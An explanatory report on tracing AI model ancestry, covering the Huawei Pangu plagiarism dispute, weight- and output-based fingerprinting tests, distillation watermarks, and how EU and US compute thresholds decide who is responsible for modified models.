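A limit on a lineage works only if an inspector can tell whether one model descends from another. Outsiders learned where Composer 2 came from because Cursor had left a revealing label in place. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI tried to determine a model's ancestry from weights alone, and accused Huawei of building one of its models on an Alibaba model.

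### The accusation against Huawei

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The model has 72 billion parameters and, like DeepSeek-V3, uses only some of its experts for each token. Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), presents the model as a new design that divides the experts into groups.

Four days after the release, HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* on GitHub. In it, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued that Huawei had made its model by "upcycling" Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters and no experts. In upcycling, a developer copies a layer's feed-forward network several times, uses the copies as starting values for the experts, and trains the result further. The developer can copy the attention weights into the new model unchanged, so Yoon and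 colleagues mainly examined those weights.

Each layer has four attention matrices, known as query, key, value and output. For each matrix, the paper takes the standard deviation σ of all its numbers, which measures how widely they spread. A model with L layers therefore gives four lists of L values. The next step rescales each list:

ŝ = (σ − mean of the list) / (standard deviation of the list)

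The similarity of two models is the correlation between their rescaled lists. Suppose one model has spreads of 0.020, 0.024, 0.030 and 0.026 in four layers, and another has spreads twice as large. Their rescaled lists are identical, so the correlation is 1. The measure compares only how the spread of the weights rises and falls from layer to layer, regardless of their overall size. If one model has more layers, the method stretches the shorter list to the length of the longer one.

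The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs of models in the paper had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar patterns.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge on 5 July. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025) and that Huawei had trained it from scratch on its own Ascend chips (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*).

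zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the accusers had also found a notice reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it had used open-source code and marked it properly. The notice is weak evidence about the weights, because a company can adapt another company's code and still train its own model. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub. A surviving copy of the page, HonestAGI's *LLM Fingerprint*, cites posts alleging fraud and saying that Huawei's team had changed the model's vocabulary. Such a change would explain why the two models divide text into different tokens, but the posts are unverified.

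### How strong the correlations are

An average correlation of 0.927 is high, but the method discards nearly everything that could distinguish two models. It reduces each matrix of millions of numbers to a single number, so the 48 layers of Qwen2.5-14B yield only 192 values. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar spreads. If the spreads of two unrelated models both drift upwards with depth, their lists will correlate strongly, and the 48 layers will provide far less evidence than 48 independent observations would. Standard significance tests for a correlation assume independence, so they would exaggerate the strength of the match.

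The comparison group was also small. The main chart covers twelve models, many from the Qwen family, and correlations within that family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Most of those Qwen models differ in size, and developers normally pretrain each size separately, so two models can probably reach a correlation of about 0.9, not far below 0.927, without sharing any weights.

Yoon and colleagues checked the method on models known to be related. For example, the curves for Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed when NVIDIA fine-tuned it. But only one of the known cases was an upcycled model, a small Qwen model that Alibaba had made from another of its own models. They also write that the pattern survived Pangu's reported training on 13 trillion tokens, but that argument assumes Pangu came from Qwen, which is the claim in dispute.

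The match was a good reason to investigate Huawei's model, but it does not prove that Huawei started from Qwen's weights. Huawei could settle the question with a checkpoint from the first steps of training. Its attention weights would match Qwen's almost number for number if Huawei had upcycled Qwen, and would look random if it had started from scratch. Huawei's statement, as the press reported it, did not offer one.

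### What counts as descent

Testers also need to agree on what they are testing for. Cisco, the networking company, has published a definition to go with its free fingerprinting tool. It bases provenance on "the verifiable derivation history of a model's trained weights". Two models are related if any of these conditions holds:

- one is an exact copy of the other
- the training of one started from the other's weights
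- someone made one from the other by compression, merging or a change of format
- one learned from the other by distillation
- a chain of such steps connects them

Shared architecture, training data or vocabulary doesn't count. Neither does membership of the same family, so Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are independent under this definition.

Distillation is hard to classify under a definition of ancestry based on weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, exclude it, treating a student trained from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher even if it imitates the teacher perfectly. DeepSeek-R1's Qwen-based students descend from both Qwen and DeepSeek models by Cisco's definition, but only from Qwen by Thakur and Khoury's.

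In doubtful cases Cisco labels two models independent, reasoning that a false accusation does immediate damage, while a licence audit or manual review can still catch a relation the test missed. This is sensible for a licence dispute. Under a treaty there may be no later review, so the drafters might prefer a doubtful result to lead to a closer inspection.

### Removing what all trained models share

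Thakur and Khoury's test compares the weights of two models directly and needs no text or questions. It relies on a common feature of language models, in which each block calculates a correction and adds it to its input. In the simplest case, the feed-forward part of a block multiplies its input by a matrix W_in, applies a simple function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W_out. The test leaves out the function and takes the product of the two matrices:

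M = W_out × W_in

For a model of width d, M is a d × d table. Training tends to concentrate M along its diagonal, and this happens in unrelated models too, so it says nothing about ancestry. The test therefore subtracts that part:

R = M − (sum of M's diagonal / d) × I

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder, R, is specific to a training run and its descendants. The test pairs up the blocks of the two models, calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of remainders, and averages the results, so two copies of a model score 1.

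Unrelated models score close to 0 because R is so large. LLaMA-2-7B has a width of 4,096, so each R has about 16.8 million numbers, and two random lists of that length typically have a cosine of around 1/4,096, or 0.0002. Real models come close to this:

| Model compared with LLaMA-2-7B | How its developer made it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuning | 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Fine-tuning and RL | 0.995 |
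| CodeLlama-7B | Continued pretraining on code | 0.336 |
| Seven other models | Independent training | 0.0004 or less |

Thakur and Khoury also trained their own language models with about 30 million parameters and compared 45 pairs. The lowest score for a descendant was 0.855, after they had removed 70% of its weights. The highest score for an unrelated model was 0.004. Distilled students averaged 0.002, although distillation had made their predictions more like the teacher's.

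The test's guaranteed error rate is much less impressive than this gap. The test reports a relation when a model scores higher than every independently trained comparison model. With n comparison models, the false alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most 1/(n + 1), which is 12.5% for the seven used with LLaMA-2. Guaranteeing 1% would require 99 independently trained models of the same architecture, and for a new frontier model there may be none. The true rate is probably far lower, but an accused government could reasonably object that this isn't guaranteed.

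An inspector needs both sets of weights, and the two models must have the same width and number of layers, which excludes some real descendants. *modelDNA* (2026), another weight-based tool, gives no verdict on a model enlarged by duplicating layers, or on some compressed copies. This is better than giving a wrong verdict, but a developer could change a model's shape to avoid a verdict.

### How much training the traces survive

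The clearest measurement comes from CodeLlama, which Meta trained from LLaMA-2 on about 500 billion more tokens, a quarter of the original amount. The score fell to 0.336, still more than 800 times the highest score of an unrelated model.

The effect of much more training is uncertain. If every further 500 billion tokens reduced the score by the same factor, it would reach 0.0004 after about 3.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek added about 1.8 trillion between V3-Base and V3.2, and Moonshot added 15 trillion between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. The actual decline could be slower or faster, because it depends on the size of the training steps as well as their number.

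Other weight tests may hold up longer. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) describes a method that looks for systematic correspondences between two models' matrices. The method linked Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.1-8B, the larger model Meta cut down to make it, with a p-value of 10^−6,918. Meta used up to 9 trillion tokens to pretrain the Llama 3.2 models, though it is unclear how much of that training came after the cut. The method also linked the upcycled Qwen model to its parent, with a p-value of 10^−361,049. Values this small rule out coincidence, but the chance of a faulty assumption in the calculation is far larger than either value.

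*AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) tested 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models and classified every pair correctly. The related pairs included models that had been upcycled or had gone through extensive continued pretraining. Each comparison took under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Tests like these would be much stronger evidence about Pangu and Qwen than the spread of values in each layer. Anyone can run them because the weights of both models are public.

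### Disguise and false claims

An owner can rearrange a model's internal parts without changing its answers, which defeats the simplest comparisons. When Thakur and Khoury did this to fine-tuned versions of four public models, a direct comparison of the weights lost over 93% of its signal. Their own score stayed the same because the rearrangement cancels out in the product M. They also tried to remove the signal from a small model by training it further, but pushing the score reliably below the threshold made the model 12% worse at its task. They tested only this one training attack on one kind of small model, so the result is weak evidence of what a determined company could do at a larger scale.

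Someone could also try to make unrelated models look related, for example to claim credit for a competitor's work. *SELF* (2025) shows the problem in two earlier tests that depend on inputs to the model. One raised false alarms even with ordinary inputs. With the other, specially chosen inputs made Qwen1.5-7B look like a relative of Llama2-7B without any change to either model. An inspector should therefore use inputs that neither side has chosen, or a test that needs none.

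### Telling a parent from a child

Thakur and Khoury's score is the same regardless of the order in which two models are compared, so it shows shared ancestry but not which model is the ancestor. Dates often help, since a model can't descend from a checkpoint that did not yet exist, but they don't show whether the later model descends from the earlier one or both descend from a third. If Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, a good weight test would find them related, although neither descends from the other. A limit on the descendants of Composer 2 would then not apply to Composer 2.5.

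Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test whether a particular model is the direct parent. They construct a third set of weights to represent what fine-tuning changed:

θ_change = θ_start + θ_parent − θ_child

θ_start is the set of weights from which the parent's own training began. For language models, all three models answer 300 questions five times each. A small neural network, trained on known parents and children, then measures how well the answers of the child and the constructed model together account for the parent's.

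The team tested the method on families of models from Hugging Face. It detected 97% of true relations in the Llama-3.1-8B family and 99% in the Qwen2.5-1.5B family, with false alarms in 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs. An earlier method detected about 80% in each, with false alarms in 33% and 21%. In tests on image classifiers, the scores also fell with each generation. They peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents, while unrelated models mostly stayed below 0.2.

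This requires access to the weights of both models, the parent's starting weights, and enough known relatives of a similar kind to train the network. A developer that disputed the relation would have little reason to grant that access.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers which model descends from which without access to their weights. The method needs only the probability that each model assigns to a chosen text, which some commercial services report. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later models in the same line partly inherit the increase. A true child should therefore differ from its parent by assigning higher probability to examples from one task, the one its developer added.

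For each possible parent, the method takes the largest rise on any task and subtracts either the second-largest rise or the largest fall, whichever is bigger. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on maths, then fine-tunes the result on translation. With invented figures for the change in average log-probability, the scores would be:

| Proposed parent → child | Maths | Translation | Score |
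|---|---|---|---|
| Maths model → translation model (correct) | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Base model → translation model (skips a generation) | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| Translation model → maths model (reversed) | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

An algorithm then finds the family tree with the highest total score. Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models, starting from Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion or 8 billion parameters. The method found the correct parent 74% of the time when it used the actual training examples, and 56% when it used similar examples. A random guess would be right about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree.

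These results assume that the inspector knows the original base model, has every model in the family and knows every task used in training. Secret intermediate models would break the second assumption. By comparison, a simple measure of distance between the weights recovered every link in the main set of trees, but not which model in each link was derived from the other.

### What outputs alone can show

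An inspector without access to the weights can compare the models' outputs. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 32 open-weight models 250 unfinished texts, such as "The capital of France is", and recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens for each text. The main version of the method reads these tokens from a layer near the end of the model. Similarity is the number of tokens that appear on both models' lists divided by the number that appear on at least one. Two lists of 20 with 10 tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33.

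| Relation between the models | Pairs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 |
| Base model and its fine-tuned version | 3 | 0.39 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.38 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 |
| No documented relation | 418 | 0.22 |

The highest scores came from models of different sizes trained separately on the same text. A threshold low enough to catch the fine-tuned models would also catch these. The top two categories have only three pairs each, but further tests showed the same effect in models from different organisations and with different architectures. After a correction for common words, the top two categories were almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.33.

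The method is better at narrowing a search. Wu and colleagues used it to look for the base models of five of R1's students among 33 candidates. The correct base came first only once, but it was always in the top two. For the 14-billion-parameter student, the top candidate was another of R1's students, built on a different Qwen model. Either their shared teacher or the similarity between the two Qwen models may have caused this, and the score can't be used to tell which.

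With access to only the five most likely tokens from the final output, the test still scored a pair of models from the same family above a pair from different families about 87% of the time. An inspector could use it on a commercial service that reveals token probabilities to decide which developers to ask for weights.

### Looking for a suspected teacher

Distillation into fresh weights leaves traces only in the student model's behaviour. To test whether such distillation can be detected, Shang and colleagues distilled image classifiers into networks with a different architecture. Detection fell to 76% for the most accurate student and 36% for the least accurate. They report no false-alarm rate for this experiment. Their procedure also retrains a copy of the suspect model from the claimed parent's starting weights, which might by itself make the two look related.

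A teacher's owner can get better evidence by marking the teacher's answers in advance. The owner slightly biases the teacher's word choice according to a secret pattern, then checks whether a suspected student favours the same words. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) compares a new method of choosing the pattern with an older one, in 100 trials each on school maths problems. The teachers were about equally accurate, at 67% and 66%, but the new method more reliably distinguished students trained on marked answers from other students. The test gives a p-value, which lets the owner limit the rate of false alarms.

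Such marks can't reveal training on answers that the teacher generated before its owner began marking them, and a student's developer may weaken the marks by rewriting the answers before training. The marks can show that a student learned from the marked text, but they don't measure how much it gained.

A developer can therefore copy much of a model's ability by training a different set of weights on its answers, and those weights won't show where the ability came from. For example, a test of the weights of the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 should show that they descend from Qwen or Llama, with no sign of DeepSeek. Without a watermark in the text or an admission, an inspector would need a training transcript (a record of the training run that includes the data) to establish the connection.

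## The European Union's one-third rule and other legal tests for a new model

Regulators have to decide who is responsible for a derivative model even when its origin is undisputed. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The Act doesn't specify when a second company that trains the model further becomes a provider too. The European Commission has set a test based on training compute, and US lawmakers have written their own tests.

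### A third of the original compute

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

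The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same extra data costs more compute on a larger model. If the modifier keeps the model's size N, the usual formula for compute gives

(6 × N × D_added) / (6 × N × D_original) = D_added / D_original

so the rule amounts to training on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For DeepSeek-V3, with 14.8 trillion tokens, the line would be at about 4.9 trillion.

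A modifier may not know the original figure. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a *Model Documentation Form*, which gives the exact training compute to the EU's AI Office and a rounded figure to national authorities, but neither to companies that build on the model. If the modifier can't estimate the figure either, a fixed threshold applies:

- 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is a model "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models
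- 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model

The fallback thresholds are a third of 10²⁵ and 10²³ FLOP, the levels above which the EU normally presumes that a model belongs in each category. The fallback is usually stricter than the ordinary rule. For Kimi K2.5, which took roughly 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the ordinary threshold is 1.9 × 10²⁴, nearly 60 times the fallback. A modifier therefore has a good reason to estimate the original model's training compute.

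A new provider has to document only its own changes and new training data. Its duties are much heavier if the original model poses systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also poses systemic risk, and the new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

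*EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one passage and July 2026 in another, but these dates are probably mistakes rather than signs of a newer version. In May 2026, the Commission's web page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still listed only the text of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown also describes the same 10²³ threshold as that text and mentions no change to the one-third rule.

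### What the Commission counts

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For a model with systemic risk, or to find out whether a model has crossed 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission uses a broader cumulative total:

| Use of compute | Included in the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other updates to the weights | Yes |
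| Earlier training of weights used as starting values or merged into the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded examples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

The treatment of distillation leaves out nearly all of the compute behind a student model's skills. The 800,000 examples used to train R1's students contain about 4 billion tokens. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, generating them with a model of R1's size would take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Even if DeepSeek had discarded nine answers for every one it kept, the total would be 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pretraining the teacher took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, none of which counts towards the student's total.

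The narrower definition is also hard to apply to RL, because generating an answer doesn't itself change any weights, though the later update depends on it. The guidelines don't mention this case. Under Epoch AI's assumption of 8 FLOP per active parameter per token for RL, generating the answers would presumably account for about 2 of the 8, so a company that left out this step would report about a quarter less RL compute.

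Estimates may also be off by up to 30%, so if a company reports a modification of 26%, the true figure could be slightly above a third and still be within that margin.

### Applying the rule to R1 and Composer 2

Training R1-Zero and R1 together took about 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining V3, roughly a sixth of the EU's one-third threshold for a new model, yet the AIME 2024 score rose fivefold.

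The rule counts FLOP rather than GPU-hours, and in FLOP the share is smaller still. The Commission lets companies calculate compute from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the fraction of that speed used. The Commission uses 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, and DeepSeek's H800s are similar. At that speed, V3's 2.664 million GPU-hours and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP give a U of about 35%. R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours and estimated 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP give less than 2%, or about 7% if its answers were four times as long as assumed. A company that applied the 35% from pretraining to its RL run would overstate the run's FLOP several times over. Even with the longer answers, R1-Zero's run would fall below the strict fallback of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

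This tests only the measure and doesn't settle R1's legal status, because DeepSeek also made V3. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, emphasises that the compute threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider.

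DeepSeek's distilled models are a better legal example, because DeepSeek trained them from Alibaba's and Meta's weights. Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens, so one pass over 4 billion tokens adds about 0.02% to that total. Yet the distilled 32-billion-parameter model was far better at competition maths than Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. A company relying on the one-third criterion would conclude that it had no new duties. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, because the one-third figure is only an indication.

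| Further training | Added compute, relative to the original | Over a third? |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base to R1-Zero and R1 | 5.5% of GPU-hours | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B to R1's student | About 0.02% of tokens | No |
| V3-Base to V3.2 | 12% of tokens, plus post-training at over 10% of pretraining compute | Possibly not |
| Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 | About 300%, unit unknown | Very probably |

The third row imagines another company doing the work that DeepSeek did over a year. That company might still have stayed below the line.

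Cursor is an independent modifier of Moonshot's model. It says it supplied three-quarters of Composer 2's compute, which is three times the base model's share and nine times the Commission's limit. Cursor did not give a unit, however, and this could matter. If it counted GPU-hours, and these exaggerated its share as much as they did for R1-Zero, the ratio of its compute to the base model's would be between 0.15 and 0.6 in FLOP. But part of Cursor's training was continued pretraining, which uses chips much more efficiently than RL, so Composer 2 is very probably over the limit.

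If the shares refer to FLOP, Composer 2's cumulative total is about 2.3 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5's estimated total is below 10²⁵, so Cursor's training would have brought the model into the systemic-risk category. Cursor could argue that Composer is too specialised to be a general-purpose model, since the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. That would be difficult to defend, because Composer started from Kimi's general abilities and writes both English and code.

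The rule therefore works reasonably well for identifying companies that have done as much training as a developer starting from scratch, but it is much worse at detecting large changes in a model's capabilities. The Commission expected few modifications to qualify at first, and its *General FAQ* describes modifiers becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The Commission wanted partly to protect the many small firms that adapt existing models, which would find a capability test harder to apply.

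### Several small modifications

Suppose a company adds 20% to a model's compute in the spring and another 20% in the autumn. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether to add the two together. The firm advises companies to keep a running total. If two different companies did the training, it would be even less clear which had exceeded the one-third threshold.

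Orrick thinks the original provider probably remains responsible when a modification falls below the threshold, even though the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell that provider anything. A commercial licence can require reports and audits. A developer that publishes its weights under a free licence usually won't know who has modified them, and it could lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models if it uses a restrictive licence instead.

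The same-provider rule is also hard to apply to Kimi K2.5, because Moonshot's added pretraining was about as large as the original run. The Commission could treat the added training as further development of the same model or as a second large pretraining run that creates a new one. The combined compute is the same either way, but the classification affects which documents Moonshot must write and when its deadlines begin.

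The Act also has a separate test for AI systems, the products built around models. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a company can become the provider of a modified system if its changes make the system high-risk. Even a small change can meet this test if it puts a model to use in, say, recruitment.

### Fixed thresholds in the United States

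California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the count includes the initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications, so a developer can't avoid the law by stopping just below the threshold and continuing under another name. If Cursor's figures are read as FLOP, Composer 2 would be at 23% of the threshold and Composer 2.5 at 38%. R1 would be at about 3%.

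Adding the original model's training compute to the fine-tuning compute causes the opposite problem from the EU's rule. If someone publishes a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, a hobbyist who fine-tunes it for an afternoon produces another model above the threshold. Read literally, the compute test would treat the hobbyist's version the same as the original, although other parts of the law may limit what the hobbyist has to do.

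An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to separate these cases. Someone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model. Less fine-tuning would have created a "covered model derivative". But fine-tuning apparently counted only if the starting model was above 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could have trained a model to just below that level and then doubled its compute through fine-tuning that didn't count. SB 53 closes that gap by using a running total of compute.

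The National Law Review describes New York's RAISE Act as covering models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute, as well as models made by "knowledge distillation", which uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, after that description was published, so the distillation clause may have changed. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

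The wording in the National Law Review would miss important kinds of distillation. DeepSeek-V4's specialists trained a student that was presumably the same size, so neither was larger. The wording also would not cover a company that used Claude's answers to improve its own model, if that model was larger than Claude. "Similar capabilities" is also hard to apply to a student that matches its teacher at maths but knows far less about other subjects.

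The US Commerce Department's export rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It exempted published weights, so foreign companies could have continued to download open models and train them further. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies had to start complying. Any future rule of this kind would need to cover updates as well as whole models, because Cursor's few gigabytes of weight changes can turn an old copy into a new version.

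Congress may replace the state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsor's summary of a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the bill would override.

### Loopholes in compute thresholds

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways to get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines, which closed some of these loopholes and left others open.

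For fine-tuning, they propose counting the extra compute once it exceeds 15% of the original. They start from a scaling law in which a model's loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.15). They treat a 2% fall in loss as the smallest they can reliably distinguish from chance, which requires

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more. By the same formula, the EU's extra third lowers the loss by about 4.2%, so the Commission requires roughly twice as large an improvement. Neither number suits RL. The formula predicts a fall of only 0.8% for R1's extra 5.5%, because it describes how well a model predicts general text, not how often it solves a maths problem. Halving the Commission's threshold would still leave R1 far below it.

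Model reuse is a broader loophole that includes distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", existing models demonstrate a task to a new one. In one experiment, the new model needed nearly ten times fewer steps to match a model trained from scratch, and it eventually did 42% better. "Reincarnation" reuses earlier training in other ways, and studies found savings of 10 to 15 times for matching the old model and two to five times for surpassing it.

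A developer could train a large teacher model, keep it private, and release only a student model below the threshold. EU law might still apply to the teacher. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product it sells. A lawyer could argue that producing the student's training data counts as such work, but the Act also exempts models used only for research and development before release. The guidelines don't settle which rule applies to such a teacher.

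Model expansion means adding parameters to a trained model and continuing the training. Upcycling, the method at issue in the Pangu dispute, is one form. Pistillo and Villalobos found that expansion took 20% to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. The Commission now counts the compute used to produce the starting weights, so a developer can't leave the earlier training out of the total. Even with that compute counted, an expanded model can be more capable than a model trained from scratch with the same total.

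### Counting upstream compute or lowering the threshold

One fix would be to apply the rules to any student whose teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student used. This would cover the incognito teacher, but it would also cover very small models. If R1 had been above the threshold, its 1.5-billion-parameter student would have had the same status, even though it was far behind GPT-4o at science.

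A stricter version would add the teacher's training compute to the student's, but the developer often doesn't know the teacher's compute, particularly if the teacher belongs to a competitor. V3-Base's pretraining data included web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, so a complete count would add OpenAI's training compute to DeepSeek's. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other text. If one teacher trains 50 students, the rule would also have to count the teacher's full compute 50 times or specify how to divide it.

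Pistillo and Villalobos also propose lowering the threshold in line with the compute that a technique saves. For reused models, they suggest dividing it by ten, which would make the EU threshold 10²⁴ FLOP. For expanded models, they suggest 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2 × 10²⁴ to allow for the largest savings. At the end of 2024, they counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10²⁴ FLOP, so regulators could have managed the extra work.

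The evidence for dividing by ten is thin. Some of the examples given for it compare the size of the student with that of the teacher, but a student ten times smaller doesn't necessarily have the same abilities. The accompanying chart of distilled models shows a saving of 60%, a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI's more recent estimate was also severalfold rather than tenfold. Almost every developer now uses some distillation, so the lower threshold would in practice apply to almost everyone. It might be simpler to make it the general threshold explicitly.

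Pistillo and Villalobos also want to count unusually heavy computation used to run a model, which can partly replace training. But the same weights would then fall under the rule or outside it depending on how much computation a user runs them with.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission, recommends counting all compute that updates a released model's weights unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. It proposes using the threshold only to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. That is a sensible use for a rough measure, but it still depends on compute identifying the right models, and the study acknowledges that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened.

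### Regulating the developer or the model family

Erben and colleagues attribute some of these difficulties to a "model-focused" approach. A law could instead place duties on any company whose revenue or AI spending exceeds a threshold, and apply them to everything the company trains. Inspectors would no longer have to decide whether R1 was a new model, and the law would cover unreleased teacher and specialist models.

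US states already do this in part. According to the National Law Review, the RAISE Act applies only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. But a developer must also have trained a frontier model, so the state still has to count a model's compute.

The main objection is that a cheap modification can matter a great deal. A company well below any plausible spending limit could afford a run like R1-Zero's on a published model. Large companies could also divide work among subsidiaries or partners. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 jointly before SpaceX bought Cursor, and a company-based law would have needed a rule for determining whose model it was. A large company, by contrast, would face the same duties for a harmless translation model as for its most capable one, unless the law again distinguished between models.

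The other option is to regulate a model family. The Commission already does this within one company when it treats later training as part of the same lifecycle. Extending this to other companies would bring R1's students and both Composers under the rules for the models they derive from, without any compute calculation. It would also bring in many minor variants. Pistillo and Villalobos cite more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. Meta can't supervise them, and most of their makers could not carry out a serious risk assessment. A family rule would need an exemption for small changes, and R1 shows that "small" is hard to define by compute.

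A workable combination might place continuing duties on large developers and require a capability test from anyone who substantially improves a published model in a dangerous field. Small companies would need to know when to test, and someone would have to pay for the testing. But this rule would at least respond to capability gains that a compute threshold can miss, as the R1 example shows.

### "N/A" under model dependencies

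All of these rules rely on developers to report where their models came from. DeepSeek entered "N/A" under "Model dependencies" in its documentation for V3.2, though it trained the model from V3.1-Terminus's base checkpoint.

The entry looks false but may be correct. The headings closely match those of the EU's *Model Documentation Form*, where a developer should list any general-purpose models "previously placed on the market" that it modified or fine-tuned to make the new one, or write "N/A" if there were none. On a plain reading, DeepSeek should have named V3.1-Terminus, which it released in September 2025. DeepSeek could answer that V3.2 and V3.1-Terminus are one model under the Commission's lifecycle rule, so it had no other model to name. It could add that it started from a base checkpoint, not from the released chat model.

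DeepSeek may not have needed to fill in the field. V3.2 has a free licence, and its estimated compute of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the systemic-risk threshold, so the open-source exemption from this documentation probably applies.

The form's dependencies field would also miss most distillation, because it covers only models that the developer modified. A correct entry for the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 would name Qwen and leave out DeepSeek. Models used to generate synthetic data belong in a separate field on how the developer obtained its data. Authorities can request that field, but companies building on the model don't see it. The European Commission's (2025) template for public summaries of training data has its own dependencies field, but it covers only models that the developer modified and that were already on the EU market, so a secret checkpoint or a model sold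 only in China would not have to appear there.

DeepSeek's account of its training data is similarly brief. DeepSeek says its research team produced the question-and-answer pairs used after pretraining, with a small portion possibly based on user input. The account doesn't mention the specialist models that, according to DeepSeek's paper, wrote training examples for V3.2. The document's dates are also unreliable, since its listed last update, 6 January 2026, is earlier than its listed publication date, 17 April 2026.

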